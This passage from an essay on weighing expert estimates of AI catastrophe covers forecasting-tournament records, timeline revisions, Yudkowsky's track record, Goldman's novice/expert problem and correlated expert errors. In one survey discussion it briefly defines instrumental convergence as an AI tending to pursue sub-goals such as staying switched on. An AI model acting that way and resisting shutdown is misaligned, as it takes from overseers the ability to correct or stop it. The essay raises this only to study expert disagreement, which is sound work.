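By the middle of 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters underestimated it more. Three of the four AI questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. MATH has competition mathematics problems, MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. The fourth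 question was about when an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI reached that level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Experts' weight after an equal start |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 70% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 78% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 68% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 79% |

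For the olympiad, multiplying each group's starting weight of one half by its forecast gives 1.15% for the superforecasters (half of 2.3%) and 4.3% for the experts (half of 8.6%). Rescaled to add up to 100%, the weights are 21% for the superforecasters and 79% for the experts. The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38% and the experts' was 3%, so the average of the two rises from 1.7% with equal weights to 2.4% with the new weights.

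Applying the rule to all four questions in turn, using the original probabilities, would give the experts 98.5% of the weight. But this counts the superforecasters' mistake about the speed of AI four times, because the four outcomes were closely related. A superforecaster who saw models do far better than expected on MATH would surely have raised her forecast for the olympiad, and the rule should use that revised forecast for the second question. If we treat the four outcomes as a single surprise and use the average probabilities, 9.7% for the superforecasters and 24.6% for the experts, the experts get 72% of the weight.

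Relative weights can also hide the fact that everyone did badly. The experts gained influence from the olympiad even though they had given the outcome less than one chance in eleven. If everyone on a panel underestimates AI, the person who underestimates it least will still get the most weight.

Over all 38 questions, the experts lose their advantage and are about as accurate as the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. On green technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that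 capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Someone inclined to expect rapid progress in every technology would have seemed a good forecaster on AI but not on hydrogen.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. Weighting every participant by accuracy would therefore have left the tournament's risk estimates roughly unchanged. The four AI questions alone give a reader some reason to lean towards the experts, since accuracy on unrelated questions, such as hydrogen prices, is little guide to accuracy on AI. But this evidence only compares two groups, and the four questions amount to a single surprise.

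Accuracy depended far more on how the forecasts were pooled than on who made them. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap in accuracy between the groups. Individuals also failed to beat the simple methods of assuming no change and extending the current trend. Neither method helps with forecasting extinction, because there is no trend to extend.

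More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, equal weights on the two groups would become 10% for the superforecasters and 90% for the experts. If he hasn't, they would become 52% and 48%. A forecaster who gives low probabilities to dramatic events gains a little weight each time nothing happens and loses a lot when something does, so a few quiet years can make that forecaster look slightly better than they are.

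### The Riemann hypothesis and the small print

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040.

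On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The panel had thought AI was unlikely to do this by the end of 2027, and the middle half of the experts had put the probability between 3% and 20%. If an expert who said 3% and one who said 20% had started with equal weights, their weights would now be 13% and 87% respectively.

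But that calculation scores a different question from the one LEAP asked. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the answer is "Yes" only if there are credible reports from the Clay institute by the deadline that someone has found a solution. Without such reports, the answer is "No". If people solved the problem with an AI's help, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without the AI.

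The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* is an interview with Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also co-wrote the LEAP paper. He noticed that Clay requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. A "Yes" for 2027 would have needed a published solution before the end of 2025, so he gave it only 2%. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, well above the panel's medians.

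The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) suggests that he read the rules correctly. On 4 December, Clay called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance, but wrote that reaching the "required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous, and defended its unhurried evaluation. An award could come after even the 2030 deadline, since more than seven years passed between publication and award for the only prize awarded so far.

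Suppose the reader splits her weight equally between Mayland and the median expert and then scores their forecasts for 2027. If she counts the proof as a success, Mayland's weight falls to 17%, because he forecast 2% and the median expert forecast 10%. If she follows the written terms and the answer is "No", his weight rises to 52%. The drop to 17% is perverse because Mayland expected AI to succeed sooner than the panel did and gave a low number only because of Clay's timetable. To score past forecasts fairly, she has to write down the event and the conditions, as she did for the estimates of catastrophe.

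Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has different terms again, requiring an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Months before Alpöge's proof, the question had only 17 forecasters, and their median was December 2035. The proof doesn't necessarily make that forecast wrong, because Alpöge guided much of the approach before Claude outpaced him, so it may never count.

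The reasons the LEAP experts gave are sometimes more informative than their numbers. One expert wrote that current AI didn't seem able to do this sort of creative mathematics at all, and several thought it would need entirely new architectures. Another cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that "We're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about these problems. The proof came 17 months later. Experts who thought AI couldn't do the mathematics were wrong, but those who based their doubts on the two-year wait may still turn out to be right. Experts in both groups could have given the same 3%, so a rule that uses only their numerical forecasts can't distinguish between them.

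### Being wrong about speed

The AI Futures Project has published enough dated forecasts for outsiders to check them. Its AI 2027 scenario depicted AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo revised this to about 75%.

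Their own expectations were also changing. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define a company as having an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only a slight further change in August.

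The large revision came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By then, roughly, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had previously expected this soonest of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

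LEAP's panel had already moved in the same direction by the spring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters had raised their probability that AI would match history's greatest technologies in importance by 2040.

A grader in February would have marked the AI Futures Project down for expecting too much, and a grader in November might have marked it down for having since expected too little. Neither grade would be final, because only events can show whether a revised forecast is better than the one it replaced. The group's prediction of a superhuman researcher in 2027 is no reason to give it extra weight until such a researcher exists.

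If the new dates are right, they affect estimates of the chance of catastrophe by a given year. Suppose a forecaster gave a 20% chance that anyone builds superintelligence by 2030 and a 10% chance of catastrophe by then if someone does. The risk from superintelligence by 2030 is then 2%. If she raises the first number to 60% and leaves the second alone, the risk is 6%. Her mistake about speed made her first risk estimate a third of the revised one, but it isn't direct evidence about the 10%, which depends on whether people can control the system once they have it.

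The two numbers are partly linked, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare. She might also raise the 10% to 15%, which would bring the total to 9%. But someone who thinks these systems will be easy to control could accept all the November dates and still think catastrophe unlikely. Earlier arrival may also change very little in an estimate with no deadline, such as Irving's. A good record of forecasting the speed of progress should count mainly for estimates where the date matters, such as those for 2030 or 2036.

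### Yudkowsky's record, and the sceptics'

She began by trusting Yudkowsky and Soares, so Yudkowsky's record matters to her more than anyone else's. In 2022 a researcher criticized that record in an essay on a forum for effective altruists, and argued that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established AI alignment researchers. Yudkowsky had probably thought about the subject longer than anyone and had developed many of the original arguments, but the researcher thought his history of dramatic, overconfident predictions at least cancelled out that advantage.

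The examples covered more than twenty years. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and thought it might soon cause extinction. A couple of years later, he guessed that his own team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. He was later very confident that AI would advance in a sudden jump, in one place, and without much computing power. The essay also argued that he had treated the early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they still had important gaps.

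Critics replied that this was a selected list. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the first two predictions, and on his website he disowns everything he wrote before 2002. He described the forecast about his own team as only a guess. He and many other researchers still hold the views behind the later examples, so calling those examples errors assumes that the essay's author is right. One critic added that nearly everyone without a mixed record has never made a big claim. The same critic thought effective altruists' move towards Yudkowsky's position over ten years was better evidence than anything in the essay.

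Some of these replies are stronger than others. It is fair to discount what someone wrote at 20, particularly if he published his own errors. The shift in opinion is weaker evidence, because people can come to agree with someone who is persuasive and wrong. On the third example, companies have since built the leading models in enormous data centres, and several companies are close in capability, which counts against the predictions of little computing power and a single place. But if AI is now speeding up AI research as much as the AI Futures Project believes, the predicted sudden jump may still come.

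The essay's author later published a long list of second thoughts, conceding that the essay had done little to show how to weigh the bad predictions against Yudkowsky's experience and should have explained where its examples came from. They were the ones that came to mind after reading old papers and mailing lists, and were meant to correct an impression that his record was exceptionally good. But the author stood by the charge of overconfidence, arguing that founding an organisation and spending years of your life on a prediction is different from writing a silly school essay, and that Yudkowsky's 1999 prediction closely resembles the one he makes now. The author also argued that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of how likely it is, since they may be early because they are quick to become certain.

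Yudkowsky's weight can depend heavily on which of his past predictions are counted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that his early writing amounted to an 80% chance of a nanotechnology disaster by 2015, and a typical sceptic gave it 1%. The disaster didn't happen, so a reader who started with equal weights would give Yudkowsky 17% and the sceptic 83%. Now suppose that in 2005 he also gave a 50% chance that AI would rival human experts at many tasks by 2026, when the sceptic gave 5%. Counting that as having happened raises his weight to 67%. The reader could justify either weight by choosing whether to include the second prediction, and there isn't much else to score because Yudkowsky has usually declined to name years or probabilities for AI.

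The essay's original conclusion, that Yudkowsky should get the same weight as other established researchers, would still change her estimate a great deal, because she now gives him all the weight. On a panel of ten with equal weights, his estimate, read as 95%, would add 9.5 percentage points to the average, and the other nine people's estimates would determine the rest.

The sceptics' forecasts need the same examination. Gary Marcus, who published the rebuttal of Coxon's warning, wrote an essay in March 2022 called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. ChatGPT appeared eight months later, and deep-learning systems reached gold-medal level at the olympiad in 2025. His defenders can reasonably answer that he was writing about reliability, which did remain a problem, and that he set no date. Yudkowsky's supporters offer the same kind of defence, so she should accept it for both or for neither.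 She should also give no weight to a forecast without a date, because it can't fail.

### Luck and early reputations

A good record on only a few forecasts can also come from luck. If 100 people guess at random on five yes-or-no questions, about three will get all five right, and those three will probably have the most readers afterwards.

In *Track Records*, the philosopher Alice Huang uses a simulation to show how this can damage a whole field. Her simulated scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each round, every scientist tosses the coin once, updates her beliefs with more or less error, and then moves towards the average view of the scientists with the best records so far. Everyone sees everyone's record perfectly. In a second version, the scientists learn only from their own tosses.

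In Huang's simulation, the scientists who listened to the best performers ended up less accurate on average than those who worked alone. Some had good records in the early rounds by chance, and the others adopted their mistaken views. Most scientists then held similar beliefs and made similar predictions, so even a long record could hardly distinguish the better ones. The philosopher Alvin Goldman has suggested that laypeople can rely on credentials because other experts award them, but the recognition the simulated scientists gave one another became a much poorer guide to accuracy.

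The most effective change was to have the scientists ignore one another until each had made 50 tosses, and only then follow the best records. Listening then improved their accuracy considerably. Letting half of them choose at random whom to listen to also helped, but less.

AI forecasting has a worrying similarity to the coin-tossing example. Researchers read each other's forecasts, and early successes attract attention long before anyone has a record of 50 separate outcomes. In the tournament, 38 questions have resolved, and only a few of those were about AI. The parallel is imperfect, because AI experts aren't guessing at random, and the reader is outside the group, so her own choice won't mislead them.

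### What a good record can't settle

A prediction of extinction can be scored only if it turns out to be wrong, because nobody would be left to score it if it came true. Suppose the reader gives equal weight to Jurkovic, who puts the chance of catastrophe by the end of 2030 at 50%, and to someone who puts it at 1%. If 2030 ends safely and nobody has deliberately slowed AI down, Jurkovic's weight falls to 34%. The fall is justified, because a safe 2030 is more likely if his estimate was too high. But it would be a mistake to dismiss predictions of extinction because they have all failed so far, since anyone alive to check would find that they had failed whether the risk was large or small. Jurkovic's estimate also covers disempowerment, which people might survive, so that part of his forecast could be scored even if it came true.

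For smaller estimates, a decade without a catastrophe changes the weights little. If Hubinger's minimum estimate of 10% and a sceptic's 0.1% start with equal weight, Hubinger's estimate still has 47% of the weight after ten safe years.

Forecasters with good records also disagree. The Samotsvety forecasters put the chance of an AI takeover at 25%, about twelve times the tournament superforecasters' figure for an AI catastrophe, though some of the gap is due to the difference between the two events. Samotsvety's members may also have spent longer on the question and known more about the technology. Those would be reasons to prefer their estimate, but they are unrelated to past accuracy, and both groups have good records.

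The newest candidates for extra weight are AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* introduces an update to ForecastBench, a benchmark of how well these models forecast real events. It cites the statistician Nate Silver's prediction that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen's that it would need one or two. Alexander's 2026 assessment is that AI now equals or beats those forecasters on traditional questions, which makes Cowen's prediction the more accurate one. Cowen is an example of someone who was right about the speed of AI progress but has long argued against predictions of AI doom.

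A commenter on the update objected that it compares a single model's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. That makes the test harder for the model, since a crowd's median usually beats its individual members. Matching the median would be a good reason to trust a model's forecasts of next year's inflation or election results.

A high place on ForecastBench is a much weaker reason to trust a model on rare disasters than on questions with probabilities near the middle of the scale. Suppose one model gives 5% to an event, another gives 0.1%, and the event doesn't happen. Their Brier scores, or squared errors, are 0.0025 and 0.000001, a tiny gap even though the first probability was fifty times the second. If two models give 60% and 70% to something that does happen, their scores are 0.16 and 0.09, a gap 28 times as large. A model can therefore rank highly by doing well on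 questions near the middle of the scale, even if it handles small probabilities badly. So a high place on ForecastBench does little to support the 12.3% that the institute's four models gave for an AI catastrophe by 2100.

The reader can still make limited use of forecasting records. She could start with equal weights, give more weight to people who were less surprised by AI's recent progress for near-term estimates, and then check how much the weights change the result. For the two camps that gave 20% and 0.12%, raising the more concerned camp's weight from a quarter to three quarters moves the average from 5% to 15%. The forecasting records available in 2026 aren't strong enough to justify giving either camp less than a quarter of the weight.

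## Judging experts by other signs, and allowing for shared opinions

Forecasting records leave the reader with wide limits on how to weigh the worried and sceptical camps. She can find out other things about the people in them, such as how they argue, who agrees with them and who pays them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how far facts like these can take a novice who hears two experts contradict each other. His novice has no opinions of her own on the subject, or doesn't trust them enough to use them. A juror with two conflicting eyewitnesses can at least find out whether each of them was at the scene and could see properly. Goldman looks for something similar for experts, and lists five kinds of evidence:

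- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's
- agreement from other experts
- other experts' appraisals of the two, including degrees and professional credentials
- interests and biases that might distort an expert's opinion
- past records

Goldman thinks past records may be the best of these five, but experts have little track record on AI catastrophe. The other four are easier to find.

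### Watching an argument

Goldman argues that a novice can compare two experts without checking their premises. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves some unanswered, she can infer that the first probably knows more. He considers quick, smooth replies a weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

In the debate about AI risk, skill in argument mostly reflects practice. Someone watching Gowers's recorded conversation with Yudkowsky would have been right to conclude that Yudkowsky knew the debate better. Concluding that he is right about extinction is a much bigger step, since a person can know all the arguments and still be wrong. When both sides are well prepared, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, neither persuades the other and a spectator learns little.

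### Prizes, praise and selected quotations

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts. In AI, people with the highest credentials are on both sides of the debate. Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, and LeCun disagrees with the other two about the danger. They won it for their work on neural networks, which takes different skills from predicting what happens when machines become smarter than people.

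Experts' opinions of one another don't help much either. In an interview transcribed on The Singju Post, Hinton calls both LeCun's and Yudkowsky's confidence extreme. *Will AI kill everyone?* quotes LeCun calling the people who warn of severe risk "professional scaremongers" and saying that those terrified of advanced AI are "rarely the people who actually build AI models". In an interview reported by Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Jensen Huang said of Hinton that "All of his predictions have been wrong". Each man judges the others largely by how far they agree with him, so the reader learns nothing from these judgments beyond the original disagreement.

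She can at least check LeCun's remark about who builds the models, and it is hard to defend in 2026. Coxon trained models at two leading companies before he resigned, and half of the published researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or more.

She should also be wary when one side collects quotes from experts who agree with it. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes warnings from other experts. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was asked about the chance of extinction soon after human-level AI and answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, says 50%. A page like this can't show how common such views are, and these two estimates don't support near-certainty, since neither goes above 50%.

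### Who gains from which answer

Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs. In it, 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap could arise without anyone lying, because interests can also affect which questions people ask and which doubts they pursue.

Almost everyone who gives a p(doom) has some stake in the answer. Huang sells the chips that AI companies need. Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026) reports that he has called doom predictions "hurtful", and CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* reports that he calls them irresponsible and unscientific. LeCun has founded his own AI company. Safety researchers depend on salaries and grants that would shrink if everyone decided the danger was small. Goldman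 warns that a whole field can exaggerate its evidence to outsiders to win funding, and that this is harder for a novice to notice than one person's financial interest, because the other experts she might consult share the bias.

Simon Fraser University's chart of estimates flags people who lead or co-founded companies building frontier AI, and describes the flag as "not an accusation of dishonesty". The caution is sensible, but the flag doesn't cover a researcher whose grant depends on AI being seen as dangerous, or an author with a book to sell.

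It isn't clear which answer serves the interests of staff at AI companies. A warning can advertise a product by implying that it is powerful, but it can also frighten customers and lawmakers. When the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, some newspapers suspected public relations or an attempt to shape regulation. Coxon insisted that the fear is not a marketing gimmick, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose measured words for the press but sound frightened in private. This is one man's account of private conversations, which outsiders can't check.

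The reader can allow for an expert's self-interest by asking how likely the expert would be to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose a chief executive would deny any serious risk 95% of the time if there were none, and 80% of the time if there were one. A denial then lowers the odds of serious risk by a factor of only about 1.2. The same executive would give a warning 20% of the time if the risk were serious and 5% of the time if it were not, so a warning multiplies the odds by four. But if warnings attract investors, and the executive would give one 20% of the time either way, a warning is no evidence of risk. Most readers don't know the business well enough to tell which description is right.

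### Do sceptics know the arguments?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience or publications in machine learning, and 111 took part. Field asked how well they knew several AI safety terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which makes the respondents look less familiar with the term than they were.

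People who knew the safety terms were less likely to hold reassuring views. For example, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. If so, readers should give less weight to sceptics who haven't met the arguments. But familiarity could also be a result of concern, since people who already worry about AI may go on to read the literature and learn its vocabulary. People who know the terms of astrology are more likely than most to believe in it, just as people who know the terms of epidemiology are more likely than most to believe in viruses, so a link between vocabulary and belief doesn't show that a subject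 is sound.

The survey contains a small test of these two readings. Field gave each participant a short text at random, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention the danger. If sceptics simply hadn't heard the arguments, the warnings should have moved them. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to distinguish from chance. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because participants read for only a few minutes and 87 people got past that point in the survey.

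The link was also weak. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Ten safety researchers took part, most of them from the fellowship that funded the study, and they were far more worried than the academics and engineers. A few people who both know the terms and worry could produce much of a correlation that small. The most concerned participants were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could say they don't know the technology. Still, 77% of the sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

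Self-selection is still a good reason to discount the worry of people who work on safety. Because worried people are more likely to choose the job, perhaps 75% of them would be worried even if the danger weren't serious, compared with 90% if it were. Learning that one of them is worried would then multiply the odds of serious danger by only 1.2, which makes it as weak as the executive's denial. Learning that one had stopped worrying would be stronger evidence, multiplying the odds of safety by 2.5. People who come to a view that conflicts with their career are informative for the same reason. Hinton, for example, spent decades developing neural networks before he began to warn about them. But the converts we hear about are a skewed sample, because a famous convert makes news and a researcher who looks into the danger and remains unworried usually doesn't.

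### The case that novices can't do this

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman's signs are the right ones but argues that the whole approach fails because novices lack the expertise to apply them well. In a debate about climate change, a well-prepared industry spokesman can outshine a real scientist with smooth rebuttals. Citation counts are easy to look up, but a low count could mean that a dissenter's work is bad or that the majority has united against the dissenter.

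Levy's argument is most convincing on whether experts reached their views independently. Agreement among experts is weaker evidence if they are copying one another, and people who reject climate science regularly attribute its consensus to groupthink. But every scientist relies on others. Co-authors usually can't repeat each other's part of the work, and biologists accept evolutionary theory partly on trust. How much reliance is reasonable varies by field, and only someone who knows the field can tell when it is excessive.

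According to Levy, people in practice use these signs to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. A reader who trusts Yudkowsky will accept his opinion of who else is competent, consult those people and find that they are worried. Someone who started with LeCun could do the same and end up calm. If Levy is right, the signs are least useful to people who don't know whom to trust or who have trusted the wrong side.

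This is a serious objection to picking a winner, and Goldman himself describes his conclusion as "decidedly mixed". But the objection doesn't justify the reader keeping all her weight on Yudkowsky, because if she can't tell which experts are better, she can't tell that he is the best. She can pool the estimates without identifying the best expert, though she has to choose how much weight to give each one. Levy's argument is a good reason not to change those weights much because of a debate performance or somebody's employer. She still has to decide whether treating experts equally means giving the same weight to each person or to each camp.

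### What a follower adds

Goldman objects to giving each person's opinion equal weight, because a guru with a thousand devoted followers isn't a thousand and one sources of evidence. Grundmann, in another essay called *Experts*, imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but can get the answer to any question from a close friend who is a famous mathematician. Max's answers are nearly always right, but consulting both men is no better than consulting the mathematician alone.

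Goldman proves the point with Bayes' rule. Take a leader who would call AI dangerous with a probability of 75% if it is dangerous and 25% if it isn't. Someone who starts at 50% and hears the leader's warning should move to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. What a second person's agreement adds depends on how that person came to agree:

| Second person | Chance of agreeing if the leader is right | If the leader is wrong | New credence |
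|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats everything | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Repeats it 40% of the time, at random | 40% | 40% | 75% |
| Checks the leader's reasons | 90% | 60% | 82% |
| Studies the question separately | 75% | 25% | 90% |

When one expert follows another's opinion, their agreement adds evidence only if it is more likely when the first expert is right than when the first is wrong. The second expert can add some evidence just by looking for flaws in the first's reasons, without starting from scratch. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about the links between experts may assume there are none. Goldman disagreed because people in the same field often take their ideas from the same third person. Goldman's view seems much safer for AI risk, where a handful of books and essays supplied most of the arguments.

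Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this argument isn't true in general. Coady thinks Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and finds the examples unconvincing. The paper also gives a qualified defence of favouring the view that more experts hold.

Even a blind follower can add evidence, because the follower had to choose a leader. Suppose a leader is equally likely to be a good one, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right 50% of the time. On a yes-or-no question with even odds, the leader's answer is then 70% likely to be right. A newcomer has a 60% chance of joining a good leader they meet and a 30% chance of joining a guesser they meet, and anyone who joins repeats whatever the leader says. If one newcomer joins, the chance that the leader is good rises to two thirds, and the chance that the answer is right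 rises to 77%. A second newcomer who chose independently raises the latter to 82%. More followers can't raise it above 90%, because even a good leader is right only 90% of the time.

Goldman's algebra still holds in this example, because these followers are more likely to repeat the answer if it is true. But the example shows that people who copy an opinion can still be evidence for it. If newcomers choose leaders for their charisma, and are as likely to join a guesser as a sound thinker, their number is again no evidence. The people who have come round to Yudkowsky's view over the years are therefore some evidence for it if they are any good at recognising sound thinkers, but a reader who can't judge the arguments will struggle to know whether they are.

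Coady also discusses information cascades, in which people follow others' conclusions against their own evidence. Suppose researchers each get a private hint that is right two times out of three, and announce their conclusions in turn. If the first two agree, a third whose hint points the other way sensibly joins them, because two hints outweigh one, and so does everyone after that. The first two are both right four times as often as they are both wrong, so the unanimous group is right 80% of the time, however many people it includes.

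### The effective number of experts

Most experts are neither followers nor fully independent. The effective number of experts is how many fully independent experts would carry as much information as a group whose errors are correlated:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of experts and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, with 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. If every expert's error has the same variance, the average of n estimates has (1 + (n − 1)r) / n times a single estimate's variance. The average of m independent estimates has 1/m times a single estimate's variance. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

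| Correlation between errors | 5 experts | 50 experts | 500 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Fifty experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as about two independent experts. Adding 450 more makes almost no difference, because a group's effective number can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. In October 2026 Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in a letter which, Constantin reports, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, those 400 people would also count as about two. The letter is politically important, but it doesn't give a probability, and the signatures beyond the first few dozen add little evidence.

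In the formula, r is the correlation between experts' errors, not between their opinions. Fifty astronomers who predict the same date for an eclipse agree because they are all right, and they may share no errors. Nobody knows the errors in estimates of AI catastrophe, so nobody can measure r. We can only look for reasons why experts would be wrong in the same way. Many of those who are worried have read the same authors, gone to the same meetings and worked in the same few organisations. Sceptics have shared influences too. Superforecasters learned on questions where dramatic change was rare, engineers may all extrapolate from systems that they can still switch off, and executives in one industry hear the same reassurances from one another.

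The correction therefore has to apply to both camps. The table uses an example of fifty worried experts who give 20% and ten sceptics who give 0.12%, the estimates from the adversarial collaboration. It weights each camp by its effective number, which is reasonable if the individuals are equally good and the two camps don't share errors.

| Correlation among the worried | Correlation among the sceptics | Effective numbers | Pooled estimate |
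|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 and 10 | 16.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 8.5 and 1.8 | 16.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 and 1.8 | 10.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 and 5.3 | 5.5% |

If opinions are moderately and equally correlated within each camp, the worried camp loses nearly all the advantage of its size, and the result is close to the 10.1% that comes from giving each camp half the weight. Correcting only the worried camp would give a lower estimate, and correcting only the sceptics would give a higher one. Levy's objection is strongest here, because the reader has no good way to estimate either correlation. Unless she has a specific reason to think that opinions are more correlated in one camp, she should use the same value for both, which in practice gives the camps roughly equal weight regardless of their size.

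### Hinton's two figures

Some experts adjust their estimates for other people's opinions before publishing them. In a question-and-answer session with METR in June 2024, Hinton said, "I actually think that the risk is more than 50%". He explained that he doesn't usually give that figure because other people think the risk is lower, and that 10% to 20%, the range that reporters repeat, "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know".

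The difference matters to anyone who wants to pool Hinton's estimate with others. Suppose his own view is 55% and the people he has listened to average 5%. If he gives his own view a fifth of the weight and theirs the rest, he will report 15%. A reader who averages that 15% with the 5% of one of those people gets 10%. She may think she has given Hinton half the weight, but his own view has only a tenth of it, because he had already adjusted his estimate toward theirs. Averaging the two people's own views would have given 30%.

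Double counting can raise an estimate too. A newcomer who would have said 1%, but averages that with an admired researcher's 61%, will report 31%. Averaging the two published figures then gives 46%, although the two people's own views average 31%.

For a reader relying on Hinton alone, his 10% to 20% would be the better figure, because it includes what he learned from people who disagree with him. To pool several experts' estimates, she needs the figure each held before deferring to anyone, but hardly anyone publishes both that and their adjusted figure. Matching figures may also result from people adjusting to one another, which is another reason not to extremise a pool in which everyone seems to agree.

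Hinton's more recent remarks make it hard to treat even his lower range as a calculation. *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns* quotes him saying that the number "means nobody's got a clue what's going to happen". In his BBC interview of September 2026, according to 凤凰网, he said it would be silly to put the risk at only 1%. He also thought the danger might be ten years away or less, though he had once expected 30 to 50. Constantin reports that Hinton answered Huang in October by saying he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The reader could fairly record his estimate as well above 1%, with 10% to 20% as his public figure and over 50% as his own view in 2024.

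### What a discount rewards

Readers who take these warnings about interests and selection seriously may want to shrink every worried expert's estimate, for instance by halving it. Some people on the edge of the field say they do roughly this. They find the worried researchers persuasive, but lower the resulting estimate because they have doubts about the community it came from, and end up near 5%.

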